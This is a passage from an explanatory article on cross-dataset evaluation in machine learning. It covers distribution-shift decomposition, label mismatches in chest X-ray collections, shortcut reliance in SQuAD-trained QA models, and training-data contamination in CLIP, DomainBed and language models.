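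Scores hardly drop in the other direction. COLING-trained detectors score between 78.05 and 82.84 on PAN, about as well as on their own dataset or better. Pudasaini and colleagues offer two explanations, which could both be true: COLING's variety may produce more robust detectors, or COLING may just be the harder test. The reference scores support the second explanation. On PAN, COLING-trained detectors score 13 to 19 points lower than detectors trained on PAN, so transfer is worse in this direction even though scores hardly drop.

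Both directions look worse when compared with a detector that flags every text as AI-written. If a share p of the texts is AI-written, that detector has an F1 of 2p/(1 + p). AI wrote about 64% of PAN's validation texts and 63% of a sample of 10,000 COLING test texts, so flagging everything would score about 78 on PAN and 77 on COLING. Most scores in the first three columns are close to these values, and XGBoost's 67.23 is well below them. Because the COLING reference scores are also close to 77, the tiny shortfalls in the first direction don't show that anything transferred well. In the second direction, the PAN-trained detectors show that high scores are possible, but the COLING-trained ones score little better than flagging everything would.

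Pudasaini and colleagues attribute the failures to cues specific to each dataset. The PAN model they analysed relied most on the diversity of parts of speech, and the COLING model on paragraph counts and how well a text compresses. This explanation is plausible, especially because some of PAN's human authors had deliberately disguised their style. But the scores do not rule out other explanations. F1 depends on the cut-off above which a detector flags a text, so a detector that ranks COLING texts reasonably well could still score badly with a cut-off chosen on PAN. Reporting the AUC, which needs no cut-off, would help to show whether this happened.

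The data preparation may also contain a plain error. The paper defines part-of-speech diversity as the entropy of a text's grammatical tags. The average for human texts is about 2.3 in PAN but 12.0 in COLING. An entropy of 12 bits would need at least 4,096 different tags, while English taggers use a few dozen, so the two numbers can hardly measure the same thing. If the classifiers received these values unchanged, a threshold learned near 2.3 would put every COLING text on the same side. XGBoost builds its predictions from such thresholds, so this might partly explain its collapse. Recalculating the feature the same way for both datasets would show how much of the 11-point shortfall remains.

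### Separating input shift from label-relation shift

The part of the drop that difficulty doesn't explain can come from unfamiliar inputs or from a changed relation between inputs and labels. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) splits a rise in error between these two causes.

P is the source distribution and Q is the target distribution. For an input x, the *conditional risk* R_P(x) is the model's expected error on x when the label comes from the source, and R_Q(x) is its expected error when the label comes from the target. If source and target labellers label x the same way, the two risks are equal, so a difference between them means there is a label-relation shift at x.

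R_P is defined only for inputs that occur in the source, and R_Q only for inputs that occur in the target, so they can be compared only on inputs that occur in both. Cai and colleagues therefore construct a *shared distribution* S, which weights each input x in proportion to p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)), where p and q are the source and target densities. The weight is large where both datasets have many examples and zero where either has none.

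The rise in error is then the sum of three terms, where E_S[R_P], for example, is the average of R_P over inputs drawn from S:

E_Q[R_Q] − E_P[R_P] = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + (E_S[R_Q] − E_S[R_P]) + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

The first term measures the input shift from the source's mix to the shared mix, and it is large when the shared inputs were already the hard ones in the source. The second term keeps the inputs fixed and changes the labels, so it measures label-relation shift. The third term measures the input shift from the shared mix to the target's mix, and it is large when the model does badly on inputs that were rare or absent in training.

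In the dog app example, suppose this time that a tenth of the photographs in each place show soft toys, which the city's labellers count as dogs and the town's don't.

| Photographs | Share in town (P) | Share in city (Q) | Share in S | R_P | R_Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On grass | 50% | 0% | 0% | 2% | undefined |
| In the street by day | 40% | 40% | 80% | 5% | 5% |
| Soft toys | 10% | 10% | 20% | 10% | 90% |
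| At night | 0% | 50% | 0% | undefined | 30% |

The app's error is 4% in the town and 26% in the city. On the shared photographs, its error is 6% with the town's labels (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 10) and 22% with the city's (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 90). The three terms are therefore 6 − 4 = 2, 22 − 6 = 16 and 26 − 22 = 4 points, which add up to the full 22-point rise.

If the city adopted the town's rule for soft toys, the app's error there would fall from 26% to 18%, a gain of 8 points. The middle term is twice as large, at 16 of the 22 lost points, because soft toys make up 20% of the shared photographs but only 10% of the city's. The term therefore measures how much the labelling rule changed on the shared inputs, not how many target errors a common rule would remove.

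Real datasets don't come with a table of input types, so Cai and colleagues train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, as in the tests of distance between datasets. They weight each source example by the probability that it came from the target, and each target example by the probability that it came from the source, after adjusting for any difference in dataset size. Examples that the classifier can't confidently assign to either dataset get the most weight. Averaging the model's errors with these weights, separately for each dataset, gives the two averages over S.

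Cai and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from US census data whether a person has a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right for 70% of people there and 61% in Maryland. The three terms were 0.78, 6.29 and 1.35 percentage points, so most of the loss came from label-relation shift. The cause was a missing input, not a change in labelling rules. The inputs left out education, which tends to be higher in Maryland, so people with identical records had different chances of being employed in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%.

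As a check, they trained another model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The terms were 0.23, −0.01 and 17.21, so the method correctly attributed the drop to unfamiliar inputs. *"Who experiences large model decay and why?"* (2025) extends the split to subgroups, since the average loss can be small even when some people's loss is large. Label-relation shift also seems to be common outside constructed examples. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) cites earlier work that found it to be the main cause of performance loss across a wide range of real shifts.

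### When the datasets barely overlap

The decomposition needs inputs that both datasets share, and very different datasets have few. Suppose the classifier identifies all but 20 of 10,000 source images as source images with near certainty. Almost all the weight then falls on those 20, and a single wrong label among them can move the estimate by about 5 points. The 20 may well be odd images, such as blank or damaged ones, that represent neither dataset. If the datasets do not overlap at all, S does not exist, and Cai and colleagues state that their decomposition is then invalid. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) makes the related point that the usual measure of label-relation shift is ill-defined when two datasets cover different inputs, and proposes a replacement.

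One way round the problem is to compare features that a network computes from the inputs, since features can overlap where raw images don't. But the split then depends on the network. Cai and colleagues tried two training methods on the same labelled satellite images, taken in different years. After ordinary training, the three terms were 2.82, −0.04 and 4.62 points. After training designed to make source and target features hard to tell apart, they were 0.25, 5.29 and 1.49. The total barely changed, from 7.4 to 7.0, but most of it moved from input shift (the first and third terms) to label-relation shift (the middle term). A large middle term for features may therefore mean only that the network discarded information needed to predict the labels.

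The method also requires a metric that averages the errors on individual examples, which rules out F1. It also rules out AUC, because AUC compares examples in pairs.

Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Why did the Model Fail?*, divide up the drop differently. They switch the parts of the data-generating process from source to target one at a time, in every possible order, and credit each part with its average effect on the score. This requires a known causal graph, and every target input must be possible in the source, so the method is no easier to apply to distant datasets. Their paper does explain why some causal knowledge is unavoidable. In one example, X causes Y and the distribution of X shifts. In another, Y causes X and the distribution of Y shifts. The same model's score drops by the same amount in both, but the correct explanation is the shift in X in the first example and the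 shift in Y in the second.

### Chest X-rays and their labels

Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, concluded that poor transfer between collections of chest X-rays comes from a shift in the labels, not the images. They trained networks on four of the largest public collections, with more than 200,000 X-rays in total, and matched 18 findings across datasets. They also reset each network's cut-off for every test set, so a badly placed cut-off could not explain a failure.

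How well the networks transferred depended heavily on the finding. They generalised best for an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs (edema) and fluid around them (effusion), and reasonably well for several others. They did worst on "infiltration", where the results were inverted between the American NIH collection and the Spanish PadChest. For pneumonia, the network trained on NIH did poorly on the other datasets, and the other networks did poorly on NIH but well on the remaining datasets. Cohen and colleagues argue that a shift in the images alone would not be expected to produce good results for more than half of the findings and such erratic results for the rest.

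This argument is suggestive but not decisive, because a change in the images can affect findings unequally. An enlarged heart is big enough that it should stay visible after a change of scanner or a loss of resolution, while a small nodule might not. The images do differ so much between collections that a dataset classifier can separate them almost perfectly, which leaves little overlap for the three-term decomposition.

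Better evidence comes from cases where the image stays the same and only the labeller changes. Two other groups had relabelled some of the NIH images, and Cohen and colleagues compared the labels. The new labels generally agreed poorly with NIH's on positive cases, with an F1 of 10% for pneumonia. Part of that disagreement comes from different definitions, because the radiologists behind one set of new labels had marked any lung opacity, and Cohen and colleagues also counted those marks as pneumonia. The two sets of new labels agreed much better with each other on opacity, but still far from perfectly, with an F1 of 73%.

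The networks' predictions also suggest that part of the drop comes from differences in labelling. In some cases, two networks trained on different collections largely agreed with each other about a set of X-rays, yet both scored badly against the labels supplied with it. The networks might share a mistake, but it's at least as likely that the labels follow a rule neither network had learned.

Software made many of the original labels by searching the written reports that accompany the images. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025) gives the example of a report which said that the patient was "here to evaluate for pneumonia" and then that there was no sign of it. The software recorded pneumonia. Two radiologists checked a sample of labels from two large collections and disagreed with many of them. Cohen and colleagues doubt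 that better software would solve the problem, because radiologists disagree with one another and follow different schools of thought about what is worth mentioning in a report.

Label problems also affect the reference score. Random label errors in the target dataset lower every model's score, including the reference, so the target looks harder than it is. A consistent local labeling habit looks like failed transfer, because a model trained on the target can learn the habit and a model trained elsewhere can't. For the same reason, Cohen and colleagues advise against fine-tuning a network on data from the hospital that will use it. The score would probably rise, but the network might only have learned how that hospital labels X-rays.

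### Mismatched definitions, formats and scores

Two datasets can use the same word for different classes, as with pneumonia and opacity, or different words for the same class. Chakraborty and colleagues examined cases where an object detector drew the box correctly but chose the wrong label. When detectors moved from Objects365 to Cityscapes, 33% of these wrong labels were close in meaning to the right one, compared with 4% from Cityscapes to COCO. Differences in wording therefore explain a fair number of these errors for the first pair and almost none for the second.

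Sometimes even identical inputs carry different labels. *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (2026) describes collections of recorded baby cries, labelled with reasons such as hunger or tiredness. An audit found 349 groups of byte-identical files whose labels conflicted across collections. Some of these conflicts probably arose when someone repackaged the recordings or named a folder, not because listeners disagreed. Either way, a classifier can't match both labels, because it gives identical files the same answer.

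Differences in answer format can also lower the score. Suppose a model learns to answer multiple-choice questions with a letter, but the target dataset's answer key contains the full text of each option. If the scoring script requires an exact match, the model gets zero even if it chose correctly every time. A smaller mismatch, such as marking "Paris, France" wrong because the key contains "Paris", is harder to notice because it removes only a few points.

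The choice of metric also matters. On the sample of 10,000 COLING texts, the random forest trained on COLING missed 139 of 6,280 AI-written texts but wrongly flagged 2,753 of 3,720 human ones. Its F1 for the AI class is about 81. Macro-F1, the competition's official metric, averages that score with the F1 for the human class and comes to about 61. Comparing the AI-class F1 on one dataset with the macro-F1 on another could therefore show a 20-point drop even if the detector's behaviour hadn't changed.

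F1 also changes with the share of positive examples. *Beyond the Fold* (2026) compares datasets of facial movements and finds that one brow movement has a rate of 21.1% in one dataset and 6.7% in another. A detector that always reports the movement would have an F1 of about 35 on the first and 13 on the second.

A researcher can look for most of these problems by having people who know the source's labelling rules apply them to a few hundred target examples, without seeing the existing labels. The researcher then scores the model against both sets of labels. If it gets 70% right by the old labels and 88% by the new ones, a difference in labelling accounts for about 18 points of the drop. If the score stays at 70%, the labels are probably not the cause. Reading the answers marked wrong will also reveal format problems.

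The same people should also relabel some source examples, because labellers never agree perfectly, even when they follow the same rules. When three readers relabelled part of the NIH collection, they disagreed about lung opacity in 10% of the images. A similar rate of disagreement on the target would not be evidence that its original labels followed a different rule.

Relabelling would not have helped with the census model. The labels were already correct, so any honest labeller would have recorded the same people in Maryland as employed. The missing information was in the inputs. If new labels match the old ones and the model still fails on familiar-looking examples, the next step is to check what information the inputs leave out.

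## How a model can pass without being robust

A model's score can drop only slightly on the target dataset for reasons that have little to do with robustness. The source and target datasets may contain the same shortcut, so a model that relies on it does well on both. *Pretraining*, the training on a large general collection that usually comes before training on the source dataset, may also have included data similar to the target's.

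### A shortcut in both datasets

Suppose one version of the dog app labels a photograph "dog" if it shows a leash and "no dog" otherwise. Another version recognises dogs by their shape and makes some mistakes. The makers test both on 1,000 photographs from the town (the source), 1,000 from the city (the target) and 1,000 from a village where nobody uses leashes. Half of the photographs from each place show a dog.

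| | Town | City | Village |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs on a leash (of 500) | 460 | 445 | 0 |
| Other photographs with a leash (of 500) | 20 | 35 | 0 |
| Accuracy of the leash app | 94% | 91% | 50% |
| Accuracy of the shape app | 90% | 87% | 87% |

In the town, the leash app gets 460 dogs and 480 other photographs right, for an accuracy of 94%. In the city, it gets 445 and 465 right, for 91%. Both apps lose 3 points from town to city, and the leash app scores higher in both places, so it does better on a cross-dataset test between them, even though it misses every dog in the village.

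If a model relies only on a shortcut, its score drops by as much as the shortcut becomes less accurate at predicting the label in the target than in the source. The drop will be small if the shortcut stays useful, so a small drop doesn't show whether a model depends on the shortcut. A reference score doesn't help, because an app trained on the city's photographs could also learn to look for leashes and score about 91% there. The 3-point drop would then seem to come from the city's photographs being slightly harder.

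Separately collected datasets can easily share a shortcut. In *Think Twice*, Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) point to shared collection methods and annotators with similar backgrounds as reasons. They add that working on both datasets is necessary for a feature to be robust, but not sufficient. A shortcut can also keep working across the documented shifts in a benchmark, or across two lie-detector datasets written from one template.

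### Question-answering models trained on SQuAD

*Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of whether OOD scores reveal shortcuts. The researchers chose extractive question answering, in which a model answers a question by copying text from a passage, because earlier work had documented the task's shortcuts unusually well. They used ten models trained on SQuAD, a collection of more than 100,000 questions. Five were among the most downloaded question-answering models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and the researchers trained the other five.

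They ranked the ten models twice. The first kind of ranking used the share of exactly correct answers on each of five OOD datasets that other researchers had used for this purpose: TriviaQA, AdversarialQA, NewsQA, SearchQA and NaturalQuestions. The second used the models' reliance on five shortcuts:

- *Question-word distance*: the answer stands close to words from the question.
- *Shared words*: the answer contains words from the question.
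- *Keyword match*: the question and the answer have rare words in common.
- *Answer length*: the answer has a particular length, usually a few words.
- *Entity match*: the answer contains the first name of the right type, such as the first person in the passage when the question begins with "Who".

To measure reliance on a shortcut, the researchers split SQuAD's validation questions into those that the shortcut can solve and those that it can't. They then calculated how much worse the model does on the second group:

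reliance = (accuracy where the shortcut works − accuracy where it does not) / accuracy where it works

A model with accuracies of 90% and 81% would have a reliance of 10%. The actual procedure, designed by Mikula and colleagues, is more cautious. It draws 100 random samples of 800 questions from each group to get a range of accuracies for each, then counts only the gap between the two ranges. If the ranges are 88–92% and 79–83%, the gap is 5 points instead of 9. The procedure tries several dividing lines between the groups and uses the one that gives the largest gap. An untried line might give a larger gap, so the result is a lower bound.

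The measure's designers acknowledge two weaknesses. A model can lower its measured reliance on a shortcut just by doing worse on the easy group, and the questions that a shortcut can't solve may be harder for everybody. To check for the second weakness, they compared the answers of SQuAD's human annotators with one another and found a considerable natural difference in difficulty for only one shortcut, answer length.

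Štefánik and colleagues compared the rankings with *Kendall's tau*. It goes through every pair of models and checks whether both rankings put the two in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

The table compares each test's ranking with the models' average rank across the five shortcuts. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1 and unrelated rankings give about 0, with a small correction for ties. Ten models make 45 pairs. The pair counts are calculated from the published ranks and exclude ties. For the last column, the researchers ran a further experiment in which they trained the same network, RoBERTa-Large, on each dataset and measured its average reliance on SQuAD's shortcuts.

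| Dataset | Tau when used as a test | Pairs in the same order | Pairs in opposite order | Reliance after training on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.81 | 40 | 4 | 15.28% |
| AdversarialQA | 0.76 | 39 | 5 | 2.79% |
| NewsQA | 0.75 | 38 | 5 | 3.09% |
| SQuAD (the ID test) | 0.70 | 37 | 6 | 3.17% |
| SearchQA | 0.25 | 27 | 16 | 16.21% |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 | 24 | 20 | 3.22% |

(For TriviaQA the paper has 0.81 in a figure and 0.87 in a table. The published ranks give 0.81.)

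Scores on NaturalQuestions barely predict which models avoid these shortcuts, and scores on SearchQA predict it only weakly. Two unrelated rankings of ten models would often have a tau of 0.25 by chance. Scores on held-out SQuAD questions predicted shortcut avoidance much better than either. For answer length alone, the tau for NaturalQuestions was −0.47, so models that scored well on that dataset tended to rely more on that shortcut.

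Three of the OOD datasets did beat the ID test, though. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen dataset can be a better guide than the average over many, since TriviaQA scored 0.81 and the average OOD ranking scored 0.76. But TriviaQA's ranking had only two fewer pairs in the wrong order than SQuAD's, and one fewer than the average ranking. The comparison may also have favored the ID test, because they measured shortcut reliance on the same SQuAD questions, and a model that gets nearly all of them right can't do much worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones.

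Part of the agreement comes from three small models that do badly on most of the tests. The rankings differ more at the top, which matters most to someone choosing a model. T5-Large ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions, but its average reliance was 4.65%, compared with 3.61% for ELECTRA-Large, the least reliant model. Among the OOD datasets, ELECTRA-Large ranked first only on SearchQA, even though SearchQA had poor overall agreement.

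The last column shows that networks learn the same shortcuts from the OOD datasets as from SQuAD. Those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much as the one trained on SQuAD. Even the networks with the lowest averages, trained on AdversarialQA and NewsQA, relied significantly on three and four of the seven shortcuts, respectively. The fivefold difference may be inflated, because SQuAD questions are a cross-dataset test for a network trained on TriviaQA. If it answers fewer of them correctly overall, the same gap in points becomes a larger percentage.

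A dataset's value for training had no clear relation to its value for testing. TriviaQA was the best test of the shortcuts even though models trained on it rely on them heavily, while NaturalQuestions was the worst, and models trained on it rely on them about as much as models trained on SQuAD do. The results therefore don't support the explanation that NaturalQuestions is a poor test because it shares SQuAD's shortcuts. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format is the cause. SearchQA's passages contain markers between sections and those of NaturalQuestions contain references, so a score may mostly reflect how well a model handles these features. If so, a model can rank high on an OOD dataset for a reason unrelated to shortcuts or understanding.

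The researchers examined five of the seven known shortcuts, because the other two weren't significant for most of their models. They acknowledge that known shortcuts are a small part of all the ways a model can fail, and that they couldn't easily repeat the study on other tasks. For natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, they found only three documented shortcuts.

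### Better scores with more reliance on shortcuts

A shared shortcut can also mislead researchers who are trying to remove it. Mikula and colleagues applied methods for reducing shortcut reliance to BERT-Base, a small language model trained on SQuAD, and tested the results on AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA. One method makes the model less confident on examples that a shortcut can solve. When they used it to reduce reliance on question-word distance, average F1 rose by 2.8 points across the three datasets and by 7.5 on NaturalQuestions alone. But the model's measured reliance on that shortcut also rose, by 1.1 points. Researchers who looked only at the out-of-distribution scores would have concluded that removing the shortcut had made the model more robust.

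Another method trains the model alongside a second one that exploits the shortcut, so that the first has less reason to learn it. This method reduced reliance on the shortcut the most on average, but OOD F1 fell by 5.3 points. The OOD scores may still have been right, because the method often lowered the score on SQuAD too, and a weaker model can show a smaller gap. But the two results together show that a change in OOD score is poor evidence about a model's reliance on a particular shortcut.

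### Checking for a shared shortcut

An easy check is to give a model only the suspected shortcut. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used fake news dataset, trains simple classifiers on the articles' metadata alone and compares this to a well-known finding about natural language inference, where models that see only the second of the two sentences do far better than chance. If a model does well with only the shortcut, the dataset needs scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions about models.

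In a cross-dataset test, the experimenter can train the probe on the source dataset and score it on the target. A leash detector would score 94% in the town and 91% in the city, so a model could pass this test without recognising dogs.

The probe shows only that a model could use the shortcut. To find out whether a particular model does, the experimenter can look at the target examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The city photographs include 55 dogs without a leash and 35 leashes without a dog. The leash app gets all 90 wrong, while the shape app gets about 78 right if it is as accurate on them as on the rest. This difference doesn't show in the overall score because these photographs make up only 9% of the target. Both the probe and this check require someone to have already thought of leashes as a possible shortcut.

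### Drawings in CLIP's training data

The cross-dataset test depends on knowing what a model was trained on. Researchers could reasonably assume they knew this when they trained networks on ImageNet, which consists almost entirely of photographs, and tested them on drawings. These networks did badly. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, did far better. It learns from images and captions collected from the web, and it classifies a new image by finding the class name that fits it best. The web is full of drawings, so CLIP may have done well because it had trained on them, though many researchers took its results as evidence that it generalised to unfamiliar styles.

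In 2023, researchers removed images very similar to those in the test sets from CLIP's training data, retrained the model and found that it still did well. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, found at least 11 million drawings, paintings and similar pictures still in the training set. It distinguishes *sample contamination* (copies of the test images) from *domain contamination* (other images of the same kind), since a model that has never seen a particular sketch of a violin may still have seen thousands of other sketches.

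To measure the effect, they needed a large training set with no such pictures. They started with LAION-400M, a public collection of web images with captions, and removed near-duplicates, which left about 200 million images. One author then sorted 19,000 of these by hand, by texture. Images that preserved fine texture were labeled *natural*, those with flat or simplified texture *renditions*, and mixed or unclear cases *ambiguous*. Two other annotators checked 3,000 of the labels, and the majority vote agreed with the original label for 93% of them.

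The researchers trained classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and used them to sort the rest of the collection. They set the cut-offs so that 98% of the validation images classed as natural really were natural, and did the same for renditions. These strict cut-offs excluded most of the collection, including more than half of the natural images. This left 57 million images in LAION-Natural and 16 million in LAION-Rendition. A few renditions probably remained in LAION-Natural and would have helped a model trained on it, so the experiment may slightly understate the effect of removing renditions.

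The researchers then trained CLIP models from scratch on four sets of about 57 million images. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images with other kinds. In one set of paintings, 101 of 1,000 hand-labelled images were natural. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets.

| Training images | Natural test images | Rendition test images |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
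| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| LAION-Natural with 16 million images replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |
| Random selection from the whole collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |

A model trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on them as a model trained on a random selection of images. The random selection had renditions in place of 13 million photographs, which lowered accuracy on natural images by less than a percentage point. The comparison is well controlled because both models were trained on the same amount of data and tested on the same images. The random selection's score serves as a reference and shows that renditions are no harder than photographs for a model that has seen both.

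CLIP's scores on drawings were therefore largely in-distribution. They showed that a model trained on photographs and drawings can recognise both, which is useful to someone who wants to classify drawings. They are not evidence that CLIP would cope with a style missing from its training data, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that this problem remains unsolved even with very large datasets.

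Some of the ability did transfer, since 17.8% is far above chance on test sets with at least 200 classes. Models that started with more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given score, so training on photographs evidently helps models recognize drawings.

The experiment covers only one pair of domains, so the result may not extend to others. The researchers also did not control which objects appear in each training set. If LAION-Natural contained few pictures of some test classes, its models would do worse for that reason, but they scored well on natural images, so this is unlikely to explain most of the gap. The largest training set was much smaller than those used to train many current models. But the ratio between the two kinds of model stayed at about 0.4 for most rendition test sets as the training set grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so there is no sign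 that more photographs alone would close the gap.

### How much DomainBed scores owe to pretraining

Many tests of generalisation now begin with a pretrained model. In DomainBed, a popular suite of image datasets, each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. Researchers train on all but one domain and test on the one left out. If they start from CLIP, the model may already have seen images like those in the left-out domain during pretraining.

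Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, divided DomainBed's images by how well pretraining had already connected them with their labels. They used CLIP, which turns images and texts into lists of numbers and learns to make the lists similar when an image and a text belong together. Before any source training, they measured the similarity between each image and a short text naming its correct class. They discarded images that scored below 0.15, because many had wrong labels, and images above 0.4, which often had the label written in them. They put the remaining images into DomainBed-IP ("in-pretraining") if they scored above 0.21 and into DomainBed-OOP ("out-of-pretraining") if they scored lower.

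The table gives average accuracy over five datasets. CLIPood is a recent training method that keeps the model close to its pretrained state, and MIRO + MPA combines two older methods.

| Model | DomainBed-IP | DomainBed-OOP | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained only | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| Ordinary training on the source domains | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CLIPood | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
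| MIRO + MPA | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| Trained with target data as well | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

Every method did much worse on the OOP images, and the newest method's small lead over the older combination disappeared. Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods mostly rely on what pretraining already provided and learn few new features that generalise.

The bottom row suggests a more moderate reading. CLIPood scores 27.6 points lower on OOP images than on IP images, but a model trained with target data also loses 15.2 points, so more than half of the difference comes from the OOP images being harder. The remaining 12.4 points are still substantial. CLIPood trails the target-trained model by 6.3 points on IP images and by 18.7 points on OOP images.

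The split also can't establish that the images it labels "out-of-pretraining" were unlike those in the pretraining data. A low similarity score means that the pretrained model connects the image poorly with its label, which can happen even if the training data contained many similar images. The researchers make no assumption about why a score is high or low. In most of the datasets, low scores were associated with small objects, such as a car in front of a large historic building. Each test image's similarity to its nearest neighbour in LAION-400M predicted accuracy only weakly. The split therefore separates images by how well the pretrained model already handled them, which is related to, but not the same as, how much similar data it had seen.

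Comparing a model's scores before and after source training shows how much that training added. On PACS, the DomainBed dataset with photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the pretrained model scored 97.0% before any source training, and CLIPood scored 96.8% afterwards. A researcher who saw only the second number might credit the source training with near-perfect generalisation to new styles. Methods have more room to succeed or fail on TerraIncognita, which contains pictures from wildlife cameras. The pretrained model scored 33.2% on it, CLIPood 58.5% and a model trained with target data 92.4%.

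Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, give another reason to doubt the standard test domains. They used a method that estimates how far images lie from a given set of training data, and found that the domains within a benchmark clustered together. They suggest that these tests are too easy for CLIP, possibly because its pretraining covered them. The clustering alone can't establish this, because domains in one benchmark usually show the same classes of object, and a model may represent a sketched dog and a photographed dog in similar ways because it is robust.

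Their other experiment addresses exposure more directly. Retraining CLIP without certain domains takes a lot of compute, so they trained an existing CLIP model so that images from DomainNet, a collection of photographs and several kinds of artwork, would be hard for it to tell apart from random noise. Its accuracy on DomainNet's clip art fell from 64.3% to 53.0%. They then trained the altered model on ImageNet with various methods. Ordinary training left its accuracy on ImageNet-R, a set of renditions, almost unchanged at 52.6%. MIRO, which is supposed to preserve useful pretrained features, raised accuracy on ImageNet to 74.1% but lowered accuracy on ImageNet-R to 33.2%.

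This fits the idea that such methods depend on knowledge of the target from pretraining, but the evidence is indirect. The attempt to erase DomainNet also lowered accuracy on ImageNet, from 54.2% to 48.8%, so it damaged more than the model's knowledge of DomainNet. MIRO also used a different kind of final classifier than ordinary training did, which may explain some of the difference.

### Language models with undisclosed training data

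Mayilvahanan and colleagues could answer their question because LAION is public. Most leading language models' developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't search it to check whether it contains a target dataset. A researcher who trains a classifier on top of such a model knows the source dataset but may know almost nothing about the text the model was pretrained on.

Open training data solves only part of the problem. Searching it for matching text can find exact copies of test questions, but misses questions that someone has reworded or translated into another programming language. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a search engine for 45.6 terabytes of public text, which found non-trivial overlap with 12 of 24 widely used benchmarks.

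In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for such rewordings in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They counted a training example as a *semantic duplicate* if learning to solve it would be enough to solve the test item. They searched all the data from the later training stages and a 1% sample of the pretraining data, using text similarity to find candidates and another language model to judge them. They found at least one duplicate for 76% of the problems in CodeForces, a set of competitive programming problems, and for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The filters that Olmo's developers used would have removed 5.8% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP ones.

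The figure for MBPP sounds worse than it is. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain one. Whether training on such code counts as contamination or as learning to program is debatable, but either way MBPP can't show how a model handles unfamiliar tasks.

A second experiment shows why a question that is new to the model can still be a weak test. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on that half and about as much on the other half, which the model had not seen. When duplicates made up only 4 in 10,000 training examples, their estimate of the rate in real training data, accuracy on the unseen problems still rose by 10 to 11 points. Training on problems merely similar in topic produced no such gain.

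They call this *shallow generalization* because the gain extended to new problems from the same benchmark but mostly not to related benchmarks. The evidence that the gain did not extend to related benchmarks is weaker for MuSR. Olmo 3 scored 28% on the related benchmark, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test was probably too hard to reveal a modest improvement.

With a closed model, researchers can only question the model. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual approach, in which the tester alters a passage, for example by hiding a word, and prompts the model to see whether it knows the original. A correct answer may come from memory or from good reasoning, and the two get harder to tell apart as models improve. A wrong answer or a refusal is also weak evidence, since the developer may have trained the model not to reproduce copyrighted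 text. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, adds that later training with human feedback can erase the statistical traces that many detection methods depend on.

Those methods also tend to need more information than a commercial service provides, such as the probability that the model assigned to each word. In *Uncovering the Tells*, Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) propose a test that needs only the model's output, and they tried it on closed commercial models. They found that a few informative words in a passage carry most of the evidence of memorisation, and concentrating on those words cut the number of queries to about a third. A clear positive result from such a test is good evidence that a model was trained on the text, but a negative result can't rule out that it was trained on a dataset, especially in paraphrase.

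Dates offer firmer evidence, because a model can't have trained on a problem written after its training ended. *Beyond the Black Box* cites a test that used new competition problems for this reason. The relevant date is the end of all training, since later stages may use newer data than pretraining did. A new problem can still closely resemble an old one, so using new problems rules out training on copies of the test items but not on earlier examples of the same kind.

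The simplest check is to score the pretrained model on the target dataset before training it on the source, giving it a plain description of the task instead of labelled examples. This requires no knowledge of the training data. Suppose a classifier of rude messages scores 90% on the target after source training. If the pretrained model already scored 89%, the source training added almost nothing, and the test can't show that what the model learned from it carries over. If the pretrained model scored 60%, something learned from the source probably did carry over, though it may have been a shortcut that works on both datasets.

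## Whether one dataset pair predicts another

Even if a model passes a cross-dataset test without help from pretraining or a shortcut that works on both datasets, it can still fail on the next target. How likely this is depends on what determines target scores. If a model's accuracy on the source dataset mostly determined its accuracy everywhere else, the best model on one target would be the best on all of them, and testing on a second target would add little. If models had separate strengths that helped only on some targets, each new target could change the ranking.

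### Accuracy on the line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that a model's accuracy on the source dataset often closely predicts its accuracy on the target. For each pair of datasets, they trained many models on the source, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to modern neural networks. They then plotted each model's accuracy on held-out source data (ID accuracy) against its accuracy on the target (OOD accuracy). The study covered more than 3,000 trained models.

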